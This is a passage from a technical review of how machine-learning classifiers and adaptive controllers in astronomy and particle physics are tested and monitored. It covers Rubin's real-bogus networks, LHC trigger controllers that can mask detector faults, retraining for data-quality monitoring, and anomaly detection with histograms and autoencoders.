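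The injections should cover each class the survey is meant to keep. For a variable star, that means making an existing star brighter in some images and dimmer in others. An injected comet needs a fuzzy outline, and a fast asteroid needs a short streak.

The position of the artificial sources also matters. Géron, Drout and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT*, inserted a picture of a galaxy into simulated Rubin images, put an artificial star in its outskirts, and varied the brightness of both. When the galaxy was brighter than about magnitude 13, the signal-to-noise ratio at the star's position was always above 5, Rubin's detection limit, even for stars of magnitude 27, which are far too faint for Rubin to see in one exposure (higher magnitudes are fainter). The software was detecting the residue of a badly subtracted galaxy. An injection test that only checked for a detection at the star's position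 would have counted these stars as recovered and reported a completeness of 100%.

In a Rubin image taken about 75 days before the discovery of supernova 2025brs, the position of the later explosion had a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.65. Most of the host galaxy was also above 5, so that value alone does not indicate an early outburst. Géron and colleagues therefore inject sources at other places in the same galaxy where the background is similar. In their tests, most false positives had a signal-to-noise ratio between 5 and 10, and none was above 10. A simple extra check is to repeat the measurement with nothing injected and count how often the software still reports a detection.

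Detections that nobody injected may include real objects. If one in ten is real, labelling them all as artefacts makes a tenth of those labels wrong. The test will then count some correct decisions as false positives, and a network trained on such labels may learn to reject real objects.

A team should also keep one set of injections completely separate from training. Rubin's has such a set, in full-camera images of the well-studied COSMOS field. On these images, the Data Preview 1 network reached 87% for both purity and completeness, at a threshold of 0.907, compared with about 98% on its own test set. The new camera and the new field presumably account for much of the drop. No injection test can reveal a failure on a kind of object that nobody thought to inject. (Some teams keep injecting after launch, as part of monitoring.)

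### Labels from people

Human labels on real detections can expose such gaps, and the poor result for variable stars led Rubin's team to collect many more labels. In November 2025, the team opened a public project called Rubin Difference Detectives, with more than 240,000 detections from the full camera. Volunteers saw the three cut-outs and had to choose "real" or "bogus", with no option to skip. If the first two volunteers agreed on a detection, it left the queue. Otherwise, it stayed until seven had looked at it.

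The team weighted each volunteer's votes by how well their answers matched expert labels on a reference set. It kept only labels that were both confident and stable, which left 8,236 real detections and 40,402 artefacts. From these, the team drew a balanced sample of 13,178 for training and 1,647 for the final test.

Human labels introduced an error of their own. Even experts tended to label faint detections as artefacts, whatever they were. Version 0.2 of the network, whose final round of training used only volunteer labels, picked up the same habit. On injected sources, which are real by construction, its scores fell with the signal-to-noise ratio below about 12. For version 0.3, the team added injections back into the training data, which reduced the problem. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues tested all three versions on the separate COSMOS injections:

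| Version | Final training data | Live from | Threshold | Purity and completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Injections | September 2025 | 0.907 | 87% |
| 0.2 | Volunteer labels | 18 February 2026 | 0.501 | 82% |
| 0.3 | Both | 9 July 2026 | 0.785 | 84% |

The oldest network did best, probably because it had trained only on the kind of source the test contains. A team that chose its model by this test alone would have kept that network, which loses nearly all variable stars.

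The result for version 0.2 is also worrying because, from late February 2026, the live system dropped detections that scored below 0.5, almost exactly the threshold in the table. If the injections were typical, Rubin sent no alert for about 18% of the real sources that its software detected between then and 9 July, and the share was probably higher for faint sources.

On the volunteers' labels, version 0.3 reached 93.1% for both purity and completeness at a threshold of 0.596. On injections in commissioning-camera images, it reached 97.5% for both at 0.301. The 93.1% completeness is another average pooled across source types. Almost 80% of the real detections in the labelled sample were Solar System objects, and about 10% were variable stars. If the test had the same makeup and the network kept every Solar System object, it would have kept about 66% of everything else. If the only real detections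 it missed were variable stars, it would have kept only about 31% of them. The real figure could be much higher, because the network may also have missed some Solar System objects. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues plot separate curves for each group of sources but give no number for variable stars, so it is unclear how much of the first version's main weakness remains.

Outside astronomers will be able to check for themselves when Rubin releases the full camera's difference images, with scores from version 0.3. Bellm, Bernardinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 2*, expect the release between October and December 2026.

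### Replaying past nights

Injections and labelled samples both test the classifier on selected cases. In a replay, the team runs the new classifier on everything the instrument recorded on past nights, in the original order and with satellites, clouds and faulty pixels left in. This shows how many alerts there are per night, how the scores are distributed and, if the replay runs at full speed, whether the software keeps up. Rubin, for example, must be able to send at least 98% of the alerts from an exposure within 60 seconds of reading out the camera.

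Checking the distribution of scores can reveal unexpected faults. When Rubin's team scored a random set of detections with all three versions, most scores were near 0 or 1, as they should be. But version 0.1 had an extra peak near 0.5, and the later versions had one near 0.3. The peaks came from image cut-outs in which whole rows or columns of pixels had no value. The network could not classify these cut-outs properly, but it still gave them ordinary-looking scores. Live processing used a cutoff of 0.1 for the first version and 0.5 for the third, so the same kind of damaged image would usually have passed before the change of model and failed after it.

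In a replay, the team does not have the correct classification for every object. They can count how many of the supernovae, asteroids and variable stars already known in those fields the classifier keeps, but this count leaves out objects that everybody missed. The replay should also start from the raw images, because an archive of alerts contains only what an earlier classifier accepted and not the real objects it rejected. A collider has no complete archive to replay, so its physicists have to rely on the random reference sample.

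The choice of nights matters because the instrument changes. Bellm and colleagues report that a slightly wrong focus setting blurred many of the full camera's early images until December 2025, and that new readout settings reduced one kind of noise from 23 January 2026. The volunteers' project opened before both changes, so its initial images came from a camera in a different condition from the one whose images versions 0.2 and 0.3 later processed. The full camera also has detectors from two manufacturers, while the commissioning camera's came from only one. A replay for Rubin should therefore include recent nights, with results reported separately for each type of detector.

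Rubin's developers also run complete pipelines on a few gigabytes of older data in their routine software tests, according to AlSayyad and colleagues. These runs take up to a few hours and can catch a change that breaks the processing, but the dataset is too small to contain enough rare objects to measure completeness for each class.

### Running beside the old pipeline

The last test before launch runs the new classifier on live data alongside the old one. The pipeline logs both scores for every detection as it arrives, but only the old one's score determines what happens next. Rehemtulla and colleagues consider this test irreplaceable because a real-time stream exposes a tool's weaknesses more completely than any stored data set.

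Most of the information in a comparison of two classifiers is in the cases where they disagree. Suppose an old and a new classifier score the same 100,000 spots in a night and differ on 800. The new one keeps 500 that the old one discards, and discards 300 that the old one keeps. Experts need to look only at these 800. If they find 200 real objects among the 500 and 120 among the 300, the new classifier keeps 80 more real objects a night, but also 120 more artefacts. The experts should also record what the objects are. If the 120 lost objects are all variable stars, the new classifier loses a whole class of objects despite the net gain.

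Running the old and new classifiers in parallel does not reveal objects that both reject, so the experts should also examine a random sample of the spots on which the two agree. The new classifier's choices also trigger no observations, so nobody takes spectra of the objects that it alone would have selected, and their labels are less certain. Training on a sample made up only of selected objects causes further problems. At a collider's first trigger stage, the new model has to receive the data from every collision before the old one discards it, which requires spare capacity in the electronics.

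A new instrument has no earlier classifier to run alongside the new one. Rubin instead tested version 0.1 of its classifier with the alert brokers from September 2025, five months before the first public alerts. Such tests check the connections, volume and timing, but without a second classifier for comparison, they provide little evidence of whether the scores are accurate.

### Acceptance limits for each class

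The team should set a pass mark for each of these tests before it sees the results. Rubin's specification requires a threshold at which completeness exceeds 90% and purity exceeds 95% for transients with a signal-to-noise ratio of 6, averaged over the entire survey. Version 0.1 met the requirement on its own test set, where every source labeled real was an injection. It kept 73.7% of real transients, well below the required 90%, although that sample also included somewhat fainter detections. Its 3.5% result for variable stars did not violate the requirement, which covers only transients.

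Version 0.3 can meet both numbers on the volunteers' labels, but only at thresholds between 0.808 and 0.833, well above the 0.5 that the live system uses. The test set was also balanced between real sources and artefacts, which makes 95% purity much easier to reach. By the same arithmetic as before, a network with 90% completeness and 95% purity on a balanced set would have a purity of only 68% with nine artefacts per real source. Anyone setting a limit on purity should therefore state the mix of real sources and artefacts it applies to, preferably the mix that reaches the classifier.

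Each class needs its own completeness limit and enough test objects to check it. If the limit is 90%, a class needs at least 29 objects. A classifier whose true completeness was only 90% would still keep all 29 about 5% of the time, so with fewer objects even a perfect result would be weak evidence. With 99 objects, the classifier can miss four and still pass at the same level of confidence, whereas Rubin's missed 26. For rare classes, it may take months to collect enough real examples. Until then, the test has to use injections, which have the weaknesses already described.

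Artefacts do not belong to any class of real object, so purity limits cannot be set for each class in the same way. They can instead be set for each use, with the strictest limit for automatic follow-up.

A classifier that fails for one class may still be worth using if the team publishes the failure. Rubin released the Data Preview 1 scores with the table of results by class, so astronomers who study variable stars know not to use the score to select them. Users can't ignore the score when a classifier has permanently discarded the data, so a classifier at that stage should not go live if it fails for any class the experiment is meant to keep.

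## Adapting to drift without hiding faults

A classifier that passes its acceptance tests suits the instrument as it was during those tests, but conditions then change, sometimes within hours. At the LHC, operators fill the machine with protons and collide them for several hours. The collisions use up protons, so pileup, the number of simultaneous collisions in each beam crossing, falls over that time. Less pileup means less energy in the detector, so a fixed energy threshold keeps fewer events with each hour.

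Software can correct for drift by adjusting thresholds, calibrations or the model itself. But a broken detector channel also changes the data, and a correction that responds only to the data will compensate for the fault too. The output will then look normal while the channel stays broken.

### Four ways to respond to drift

| Response | What it corrects | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | Nothing | A small fault, if the team is used to seeing the output drift |
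| Scheduled recalibration | Slow changes, such as ageing sensors | A fault already present during the calibration, which becomes part of the new reference |
| Thresholds moved by a controller | Changes in the event rate over minutes or hours | Any fault that raises or lowers the rate |
| Retraining | Changes in the pattern of the data | Any fault in the new training data, which the model learns as normal |

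Fixed settings leave most faults visible, but completeness falls as conditions drift from those the designers assumed. The other three responses restore performance, but each removes some of the evidence of faults.

Scheduled recalibration is the easiest form of adaptation to supervise, because it happens at known times and somebody can compare the new values with the old ones. For example, the GstLAL search adapts to the detectors' current noise spectrum once a week, and Adhicary and colleagues describe a program called Sherlog that now prepares and launches this job. Drift goes uncorrected between calibrations, so if a sensor loses 1% of its gain every week and the team calibrates it monthly, its readings are about 4% too low by the end of the month. A controller reacts much faster, but it removes the step where a person would have looked at the change.

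### The self-driving trigger

In *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive controller on two triggers. The controller is software that automatically adjusts thresholds as conditions change. The energy-sum trigger adds up the transverse momentum of an event's jets (narrow sprays of particles) and keeps the event if the total is above a threshold. The anomaly trigger uses an anomaly score, which measures how different a model finds the event from its training data. The model is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It compresses 25 numbers (three for each of up to eight jets, plus a measure of pileup) into two. The worse the rebuilt version matches the original, the higher the score.

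The controller works in a loop. It takes a batch of 20,000 events and counts how many pass the current threshold, which gives the rate at which the trigger would accept collisions. The target is 100 kHz, or one beam crossing in 400. The difference between the measured rate and the target is the error e. For batch n, the controller changes the threshold by

Δu = K_p eₙ + K_d (eₙ − eₙ₋₁)

and applies the new threshold to the next batch. The first term is proportional to the error. If K_p were 0.2 GeV per kHz, for instance, a rate of 110 kHz would raise the threshold by 2 GeV. The second term, the derivative, responds to whether the error is growing or shrinking. Engineers often add a third term for the sum of all past errors, but it made no significant difference here, and even the derivative helped only modestly. Emami and colleagues chose the two constants by trying a grid of values on simulated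 data and kept them for the test on real data.

For that test, Emami and colleagues used a CMS run from 2016 that lasted 16 hours 28 minutes. The sample contained 1.99 million events that CMS had kept at random, so no earlier trigger decision had shaped it. They report about 12 minutes between updates, although dividing the length of the run by its roughly 100 batches gives closer to 10. With a fixed threshold, the rate fell steadily through the run. The controller held the rate near 100 kHz by lowering the threshold.

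To measure completeness, the study matched the real events with simulated signals at the same pileup. The signals were top quark pairs and a hypothetical Higgs boson decay that ends in four b quarks. Over the whole run, the controller kept up to 25% more of these signals than a fixed threshold did. When the background was also simulated, the gain was up to 70%.

An experiment would probably gain less than the 25% in practice. The test compared the controller with a threshold that stayed fixed for 16 hours, but Anzalone (2026) mentions in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* that experts change some trigger settings during data taking. The test also replayed recorded data, so the controller has not yet run a live trigger.

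More importantly for reliability, none of the tests included a detector fault. The main disturbance was the smooth decline in pileup. Because the signals were simulated and matched to the data only by pileup, a channel that failed during the run would have affected the signals only through the threshold. Emami and colleagues also leave open how to record the constantly changing trigger configuration and how people should intervene.

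A real trigger system has hundreds of selections that share one bandwidth limit, so the team also tried to control both thresholds together. This controller minimises a cost, which in the simplest version is

C = |r − 100 kHz| / 4 kHz + (1 − ε) / 0.05

where r is the total rate and ε the completeness for the simulated signals. Missing the target by 4 kHz therefore costs as much as losing five percentage points of signal. The controller tries a 10 × 10 grid of threshold pairs near the current one and averages the best pairs from the last five batches. It performed almost as well as an idealised controller that knew the next batch in advance. Other versions of the cost reserved half the bandwidth for events that only the anomaly trigger selects, or penalised events that need a lot of computing time later.

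### How the controller hides a noisy channel

Suppose that one detector channel starts producing false high-energy signals, and that these add 30 kHz to the trigger rate whatever the threshold. The total jumps from 100 to 130 kHz. To bring it back to 100, the controller has to cut the genuine background to 70 kHz. If the background above a threshold E falls as exp(−E / 20 GeV), the threshold must rise by ΔE, where

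exp(−ΔE / 20 GeV) = 0.7, so ΔE = 20 GeV × ln(1/0.7) ≈ 7.1 GeV.

Signals usually have more energy than background. If the signal falls as exp(−E / 60 GeV), the fraction that passes the higher threshold is exp(−7.1/60), or about 0.89. The experiment loses 11% of its signal while the displayed rate stays at 100 kHz.

The display does show a brief jump. With K_p at 0.2 GeV per kHz and no derivative term, successive readings would be 130, 104 and 101 kHz. But only about 50 events in a batch of 20,000 pass the trigger, so random fluctuations shift each reading by about 14 kHz. A reading of 130 kHz is only about two standard deviations high, and one or two such readings would occur by chance in a run of 100 batches. A live trigger would accept far more events between updates, so the jump would be unmistakable, though just as short.

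The controller limits the damage. Without it, 130 kHz would arrive at a readout built for 100 kHz, and if the excess were lost at random, the experiment would lose 23% of its signal. But switching off the bad channel would recover nearly all of the signal, and because the controller keeps the rate steady, nobody has a reason to look for a faulty channel.

A dead region causes the opposite problem. Suppose 30% of the detector stops responding, which removes 30% of both background and signal. The rate drops to 70 kHz, so the controller lowers the threshold by 7.1 GeV to restore it. The working part of the detector now keeps about 13% more signal than before, but the whole experiment keeps only 0.7 × 1.13, or 79%, of the signal it kept before.

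The simulated signals that Emami and colleagues' controller uses would help only with the noisy channel, where the completeness calculated from them would fall by 11%, the correct amount. For the dead region, that completeness would rise by 13%, because the simulated detector has no dead region.

### Limits on the controller

In both examples the controller removes the fault's effect on the rate by moving the threshold, so a team should monitor the threshold as closely as the rate. The threshold also moves when there is no fault. If falling pileup halves the background over a run, the threshold drops by 20 GeV × ln 2, or about 14 GeV. The useful quantity to monitor is therefore the difference between the actual threshold and the threshold expected from earlier fills at the same pileup.

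This difference shows the noisy channel clearly. In the test on recorded data, chance fluctuations in the rate would move the threshold by about 2.8 GeV from batch to batch. A shift of 7.1 GeV is 2.5 times that, which is suggestive. Averaging over five batches reduces the fluctuations to about 1.3 GeV, less than a fifth of the shift, so the team would detect the fault within about an hour.

Limiting the step size keeps a sudden fault visible for longer. A 14 GeV drop over 100 updates needs only 0.14 GeV per update. If the controller works from a smoothed rate and can move by at most 0.5 GeV per update, it can follow the pileup easily but needs 15 updates, or about two and a half hours, to compensate for the noisy channel. The rate stays above 100 kHz throughout.

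A slowly worsening fault can still stay under the step limit, so the controller also needs a limit on its range. A fixed range works poorly because it would have to allow the normal drop of 14 GeV, which leaves ample room for a fault that shifts the threshold by 7 GeV. The range should instead follow the predicted threshold, for example by allowing 3 GeV on either side. Emami and colleagues' two-trigger controller searches only near its current setting, but the search area moves with the thresholds, so this limits the size of each step and not the total distance moved.

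When the threshold reaches the edge of its range and no logged change in the beam or the detector explains why, the controller should freeze and alert somebody. Freezing can cost signal in the short term. In the example, going back to the original threshold loses 23% of the signal instead of 11%. If someone switches off the channel within half an hour, the total loss is equivalent to about 7 minutes of data. An unnoticed loss of 11% over a 16-hour run is equivalent to about an hour and three quarters. A team without spare bandwidth could let the controller keep working and rely on the alarm, but freezing has the further advantage that all the affected data share one known threshold. (An independent check is to apply the original threshold to a reference sample that the trigger has not selected.)

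### A controller trained by trial and error

Anzalone describes a follow-up study in which Ding and colleagues trained a controller by reinforcement learning, where software tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The reward was higher when the rate stayed within a tolerance band around the target and when the trigger kept more simulated signal, and lower after large threshold changes. The software also limited the size of each change and kept the threshold within a fixed range.

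One method of training the controller failed when conditions shifted. It compared a group of possible threshold changes and reinforced the better ones, but often none of them would have brought the rate into the band, so the controller learned to choose among bad options. Ding and colleagues fixed this by first keeping only the changes that came closest to the target rate.

They trained the controller on simulated data and tested it on the same CMS run without further training. It kept the energy-sum trigger's rate within the band 99% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventional control loop. For the anomaly trigger, the figures were 69% and 41%. The steadier rate did not bring much more signal. On the energy-sum trigger, completeness rose by at most 0.35 percentage points for top quarks and fell by about 2 points for the Higgs decay.

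When a controller keeps the rate in the band 99% of the time, faults are even harder to see in the rate, so monitoring the threshold becomes more important. Anzalone also suggests training controllers on human experts' past adjustments, but points out that the logs lack the events that the trigger rejected. Each of Ding and colleagues' controllers handles only one threshold, and coordinating hundreds of them remains an open problem.

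### Retraining on new data

A threshold is a single number, so moving it cannot correct for a change in the pattern of the data. Retraining can, but the model may then learn a fault as part of the normal pattern. Julson, Reinhardt and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Continual Learning via Ensemble-Based Depth-Wise Masked Autoencoders for Data Quality Monitoring*, using a network designed to detect broken channels in one part of the CMS hadron calorimeter.

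The network receives maps of how many hits each calorimeter cell recorded in about 23 seconds. During training, the software hides half of each map and the network learns to reconstruct the whole. In use, the software scores each cell by comparing the network's error there with the mean and spread of that cell's error on good data, over five maps at a time. It raises an alarm if one cell's score stands out clearly from all the others. To test this, the team took good maps and multiplied the count in one random cell by a factor, such as 0 for a dead channel or 0.8 for one that reads 20% low.

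A network trained on one run from 2018 found every dead channel in other maps from that run, and 97% of the channels reading 20% low. The team then tried it on 26 runs from 2018 and 2022. The average number of hits had fallen by about 60% between the last 2018 run and the first 2022 run, and almost tripled during the 2022 runs. They compared the unchanged network with four ways of keeping it up to date:

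| Method | Dead channels missed | Channels reading 20% low missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 45.1% | 75.3% | 7.9% |
| Same network, error statistics updated for each run | 0.3% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Ensemble of networks from recent runs, old statistics | 0.0% | 9.2% | 28.3% |
| Ensemble, updated statistics | 0.0% | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| Only the newest network | 0.2% | 12.2% | 0.3% |

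The ensemble contains up to four sets of networks, each trained on a different run. A new set replaces the oldest one after each run, and an alarm from any network counts as an alarm from the ensemble.

The unchanged network missed so many faults because its errors become large in every cell, so no single cell stands out and the network classifies the map as normal. Julson and colleagues regard this as useful in an ensemble, where an outdated network tends to raise no alarm and the decision depends on better ones. A network used alone would fail silently, because a lack of alarms looks the same as a healthy detector. The alarm rule can also miss two equally bad cells, since neither stands out from the other. The team tested only one fault at a time, but suggests checking the gap between each successive pair of scores to find several.

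Updating the error statistics brought most of the improvement and needed no retraining, but it requires data without faults. Suppose the network predicts 100 hits per map in a cell, is typically off by 10, and the cell dies. Over five maps the errors add up to 500, while the expected spread of that sum is √5 × 10, or about 22. The cell's score is the ratio of the two, also about 22, so the cell stands out. But if the team updates the statistics with data in which the cell is already dead, an error of 100 becomes normal for that cell, its score drops to 0, and the monitoring no longer shows the fault.

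Certified data can contain large faults. In 2018, a 40-degree section of this part of the calorimeter lost power. The maps in the study show the gap, although CMS had certified the data as suitable for physics. The gap was widely known, but a network trained on those maps would still learn to treat an empty section as normal. Before each update, a team should therefore compare the new statistics with the old ones cell by cell and explain any large change, as it would for a change in a controller's threshold.

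Julson and colleagues conclude that the ensemble improves the system. It missed slightly fewer faults than the newest network alone but raised four times as many false alarms. If 100 of every 100,000 checks involved a channel reading 20% low, the ensemble would find 89 of those faults and raise about 1,200 false alarms, while the newest network would find 88 and raise about 300. For rare faults, the newest network alone seems the better choice as long as retraining never fails, but the ensemble offers some protection if one retraining goes wrong.

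### Forgetting earlier conditions

A network retrained only on recent data can lose accuracy under earlier conditions, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This matters when an instrument returns to old settings, as accelerators often do. In *Towards Continual Machine Learning for Particle Accelerators*, Rajput, Schram and colleagues measured the effect at the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee. The laboratory wants to predict when the beam is about to go astray so it can stop the beam before damage occurs.

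The model is an autoencoder trained on normal beam pulses. Its input is 10,000 measurements from a section of the beam's current, plus 21 machine settings. The settings let the model distinguish deliberate changes from unexpected ones. In an earlier study at the same accelerator, a different model with the settings as input was about 40% better at catching anomalies than one without them, at the same false-positive rate. A model like this still cannot account for unmeasured changes, such as equipment wear.

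Rajput and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 14 configurations of the machine in the order they occurred, using 1,000 pulses from each for training and validation. One version was trained on only the newest pulses at each step. The other used replay, which mixes stored pulses from earlier configurations into the new training data. After each step, they measured the average reconstruction error over all configurations so far. Without replay, the error stayed low for the first five configurations and then rose, while with replay it remained stable throughout.

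It is not yet clear whether replay also helps to predict faults. An autoencoder flags a pulse as anomalous when it reconstructs the pulse badly, so one that reconstructed every pulse well, including faulty ones, would have a low average error but could not warn of faults. Rajput and colleagues plan to compare the methods by how many anomalies they predict. After a repair, teams should remove stored pulses recorded while the equipment was worn, because replaying them would lead the model to keep treating that condition as normal.

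### Calibrating from a physical law

Retraining is safer if something other than the recent data determines the right answer. In *Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints*, Rejmund and Lemasson (2026) calibrate VAMOS++, a spectrometer in France that identifies ions produced in nuclear collisions. They use the fact that an atomic nucleus contains whole numbers of protons and neutrons.

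VAMOS++ measures an ion's speed and the ratio of its mass number A to its charge q. To separate the two, it also needs the ion's energy, which comes from a gas-filled detector with ten segments. The software multiplies each segment's raw signal by a calibration coefficient, adds up the results to get the energy E, and calculates

q = E / [u (γ − 1) (A/q)]

where u is the energy equivalent of one atomic mass unit and γ depends on the speed. Rounding q to a whole number and multiplying it by the measured ratio gives A.

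An ion with A = 100 and q = 40 has an A/q ratio of 2.5. If the calibration makes the energy 2.5% too high, q comes out as 41 and A as 102.5, which is impossible because A must be a whole number. A larger error could give q = 42 and A = 105, which is wrong but possible. But other ions have other ratios, and a wrong calibration will not give whole numbers for all of them.

Training starts from a rough value for the average charge. The software then tries shifting the predicted charges by up to three units in either direction and chooses the shift that brings the masses closest to whole numbers. It uses the shifted charges as labels for part of the data, resets the model and trains it again. Without the reset, early mistakes could remain in the model and produce labels that confirm them. With ten million events, eight of these cycles took about six minutes. The final coefficients differed by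 less than 0.5% when training started from an average charge of 36, 39 or 42. The typical error in the charge was 0.198 units, compared with 0.177 for a specialised network that needed labelled data.

This calibration can also hide faults, because if the gas pressure changes or an amplifier weakens, the coefficients adjust and the masses still come out as whole numbers. Rejmund and Lemasson therefore treat the coefficients as measurements of the detector's condition and recalculate them every 12 hours. They also limit each coefficient to a preset range, so the calibration cannot fully absorb a very large change. They do not test how quickly a sudden fault would show up, and a problem that lasted only an hour or two could be hard to see in 12-hour values.

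Because the model has only ten coefficients, it also cannot correct for a defect that affects one spot. When Rejmund and Lemasson compared their charges with the specialised network's at each position, the differences formed a pattern that matched the wires supporting the detector's entrance window, which are 30 millimetres apart. The specialised network corrects for such defects, so its results alone would not have revealed them. Running a simple calibration alongside a more flexible one can therefore show which defects the flexible one is correcting.

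The method needs a physical law that restricts the answer this tightly, and many instruments have no such law. Rejmund and Lemasson add that the conditions under which training converges need more study.

### Signals that contaminate the noise estimate

Gravitational-wave searches adapt their noise estimate to the data, which risks counting real signals as noise. The GstLAL search builds its estimate from events seen in a single detector and saves a copy every four hours. It leaves out confirmed signals, but an unrecognised one stays in the estimate until somebody removes it.

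As a simplified example, suppose that noise has produced one event above a certain score in a year of data. A new candidate with that score has a false-alarm rate of one per year, which is below the limit of one per six months for the "significant" label. If the noise sample also contains two unrecognised signals with higher scores, the count is three, and the same candidate has a false-alarm rate of one per four months, which is too high for the label.

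By the time people confirm a signal, its data may already be in the estimate. The GstLAL team therefore wrote a tool that removes the signal's contribution. It finds the right version of the analysis, subtracts the counts, checks the result and reports its progress. Adhicary and colleagues say that automating these steps reduces the risk of mistakes when the people on shift are busy or tired.

The tool depends on people recognising the signal. Ten of the 86 strong candidates from the first part of the run had no positive verdict at the time, so their data presumably stayed in the live estimate. The effect was probably small, because the live search had given these candidates low significance. If experts instead confirm a burst of detector noise as a signal, the tool removes it from the noise sample, and similar bursts will look more significant in future.

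The team also started the third part of the run with the noise estimate from the second, so the search reached a stable estimate sooner. Only a few hours separated the two parts, so the detectors had hardly changed. After a long shutdown with upgrades, like the current one, the detectors' noise may be different, and it would be safer to estimate it again from new data.

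## Judging data quality automatically

Recalibrating an instrument or retraining a model requires data that has already been judged sound. Physicists call this checking of data "data quality monitoring". Anzalone points out that an unnoticed fault can invalidate an entire analysis, while an overcautious check discards good data and reduces the analysis's statistical power.

### Shifters and certified lists

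At a collider, the first check happens during data taking. Members of the collaboration called shifters take turns in the control room watching histograms of quantities such as the number of hits in each part of the detector. The histograms cover only a fraction of the events, because they have to appear almost in real time. For the CMS electromagnetic calorimeter, which measures electrons and photons, software applies fixed limits to the counts and colours each region green for good, red for bad or brown for a known problem.

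Fuller checks follow once the data are in storage. Experts and software compare histograms with references and record any defects for each short period. ATLAS divides its runs into luminosity blocks of typically one minute, and CMS uses periods of about 23 seconds. The recorded defects determine which blocks enter the Good Run Lists, the lists of data that physicists can use. *MEDIC* (Bassa, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) notes that detectors have enough redundancy for physicists to work around many local faults, as long as somebody records them. It also notes that data rejected during the live check receive no further processing, so a false alarm in the control room can do more harm than one during later certification.

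### How many alarms are false

Large experiments produce far more histograms than shifters can look at. According to *ARGUS* (Benslama, 2026), the ATLAS software checks tens of thousands of them every minute. Suppose it checks 10,000 histograms, and each has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. Each round of checks then produces 10 false alarms on average (10,000 × 0.001), even if the detector is working perfectly.

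Stricter limits reduce the number of false alarms, but they also miss more faults. To get only one false alarm in 100 checks, the team would have to lower the chance of a false alarm for each histogram to one in a million. If the test value follows a normal distribution, this moves the threshold from 3.1 to 4.75 standard deviations. A fault that shifts the value by four standard deviations would then raise an alarm only 23% of the time, down from 82%.

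False alarms also outnumber real ones when faults are rare. Suppose that 2% of periods are bad, and that a detector of bad data catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 periods:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad periods | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Good periods | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All periods | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flags (28%) are right. Catching the 10 bad periods the detector missed would barely change that share. For nine out of ten flags to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.2% of good periods.

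Real faults usually last, so a team can wait for two flags in a row before acting. If errors in successive periods were independent, this rule would wrongly flag 0.25% (0.05²) of good periods and still catch 90% of bad ones, and 88% of its flags would be right. In practice, the cause of one false alarm often causes the next one too, so the false alarm rate will probably be higher than 0.25%.

### Comparing histograms with a reference

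The oldest automatic method compares each histogram with one from a period known to be good. A chi-squared test squares the difference in each bin, divides it by the variance expected from chance, and adds up the results. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

Benslama tested both on artificial histograms with known distortions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught every shift of the mean down to a tenth of the histogram's width but was barely sensitive to equal growth in both tails. The chi-squared test was better at finding changes in the tails or in a few neighbouring bins. Each raised one false alarm in 1,500 undistorted pairs, or 0.07%. With only one event to go on, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%, or nearly 40 false alarms in 10,000 histograms.

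Choosing the reference data is harder than choosing the statistical test. Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, measured the effect of the reference using 39,828 luminosity blocks from 217 runs of real collisions in 2015 and 2016. Chi-squared per degree of freedom should be about 1 if two histograms differ only by chance. Good blocks had a median of 1.1 when compared with the rest of their own run and 5.9 when compared with other runs, because pileup, detector conditions and the trigger's list of selections change from run to run.

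To see how much this matters, Wang added artificial faults to real events and set each method's threshold on earlier runs, aiming for false alarms in 1% of good blocks. A fixed reference from earlier runs gave false alarms in 9% of good blocks. With the threshold adjusted to give exactly 1%, it detected only 7% of the faulty blocks. A reference fitted to the block's own run detected 25%, but it needs the whole run, so it suits certification better than live monitoring.

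A reference from the same run also cannot reveal a fault that lasts for the whole run. For example, all 2.35 million events that Wang read from certified run 300908 carry an error flag from the liquid-argon calorimeter, and they contain almost no particle jets in the region closest to the beam. Standard analyses discard flagged events, so they exclude this run completely. But the run is still on the Good Run List, and nine others looked more unusual when Wang compared whole runs with each other.

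### Autoencoders trained on good data

An autoencoder needs no examples of faults. Trained only on good data, it should reconstruct good data well and faulty data badly. The reconstruction error, ‖x − x′‖², is the sum of the squared differences between an input x and its reconstruction x′. The software can also calculate this error separately for each part of the detector, which shows where the fault is.

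CMS has used such a network to monitor its electromagnetic calorimeter live since 2022, first for the central barrel and from 2023 for the two endcaps. Every 23 seconds, the network receives a map of the hits in each tower, a group of neighbouring crystals, and the software calculates the reconstruction error for every tower (Harilal, Park and Paulini, 2024, *Anomaly Detection Based on Machine Learning for the CMS Electromagnetic Calorimeter*).

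Towers near the beam normally receive more hits, so their errors are larger when they fail. The software corrects for this by dividing each error by the tower's average number of hits. It then multiplies the errors from three successive maps to distinguish persistent faults from brief fluctuations. A faulty tower with an error of 10 in every map has a product of 1,000, while a good tower with errors of 10, 1 and 1 has a product of 10. Averaging the errors would give 10 and 4, a much smaller difference.

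The team tested the network by adding artificial faults to good maps and setting the threshold to catch 99% of the faulty towers. The table gives the false discovery rate, the fraction of flagged towers that were good.

| Artificial fault | No corrections | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Barrel, whole module missing | 3.6% | 0.13% |
| Barrel, one dead tower | 51% | 4.1% |
| Barrel, one tower with too many hits | 2.8% | below 0.01% |
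| Endcaps, whole sector missing | 28–29% | 0.06–0.18% |
| Endcaps, one dead tower | 86% | 1.4–4.4% |

These rates depend on how many faults the test contains. If each barrel map had one dead tower, a rate of 4.1% would mean about one wrong flag in every 24 maps. The barrel has 2,448 towers, so the error rate per tower would be very low, at about one in 60,000. But a barrel with no faults would still show a false red tower about every nine minutes, and all of its flags would be false.

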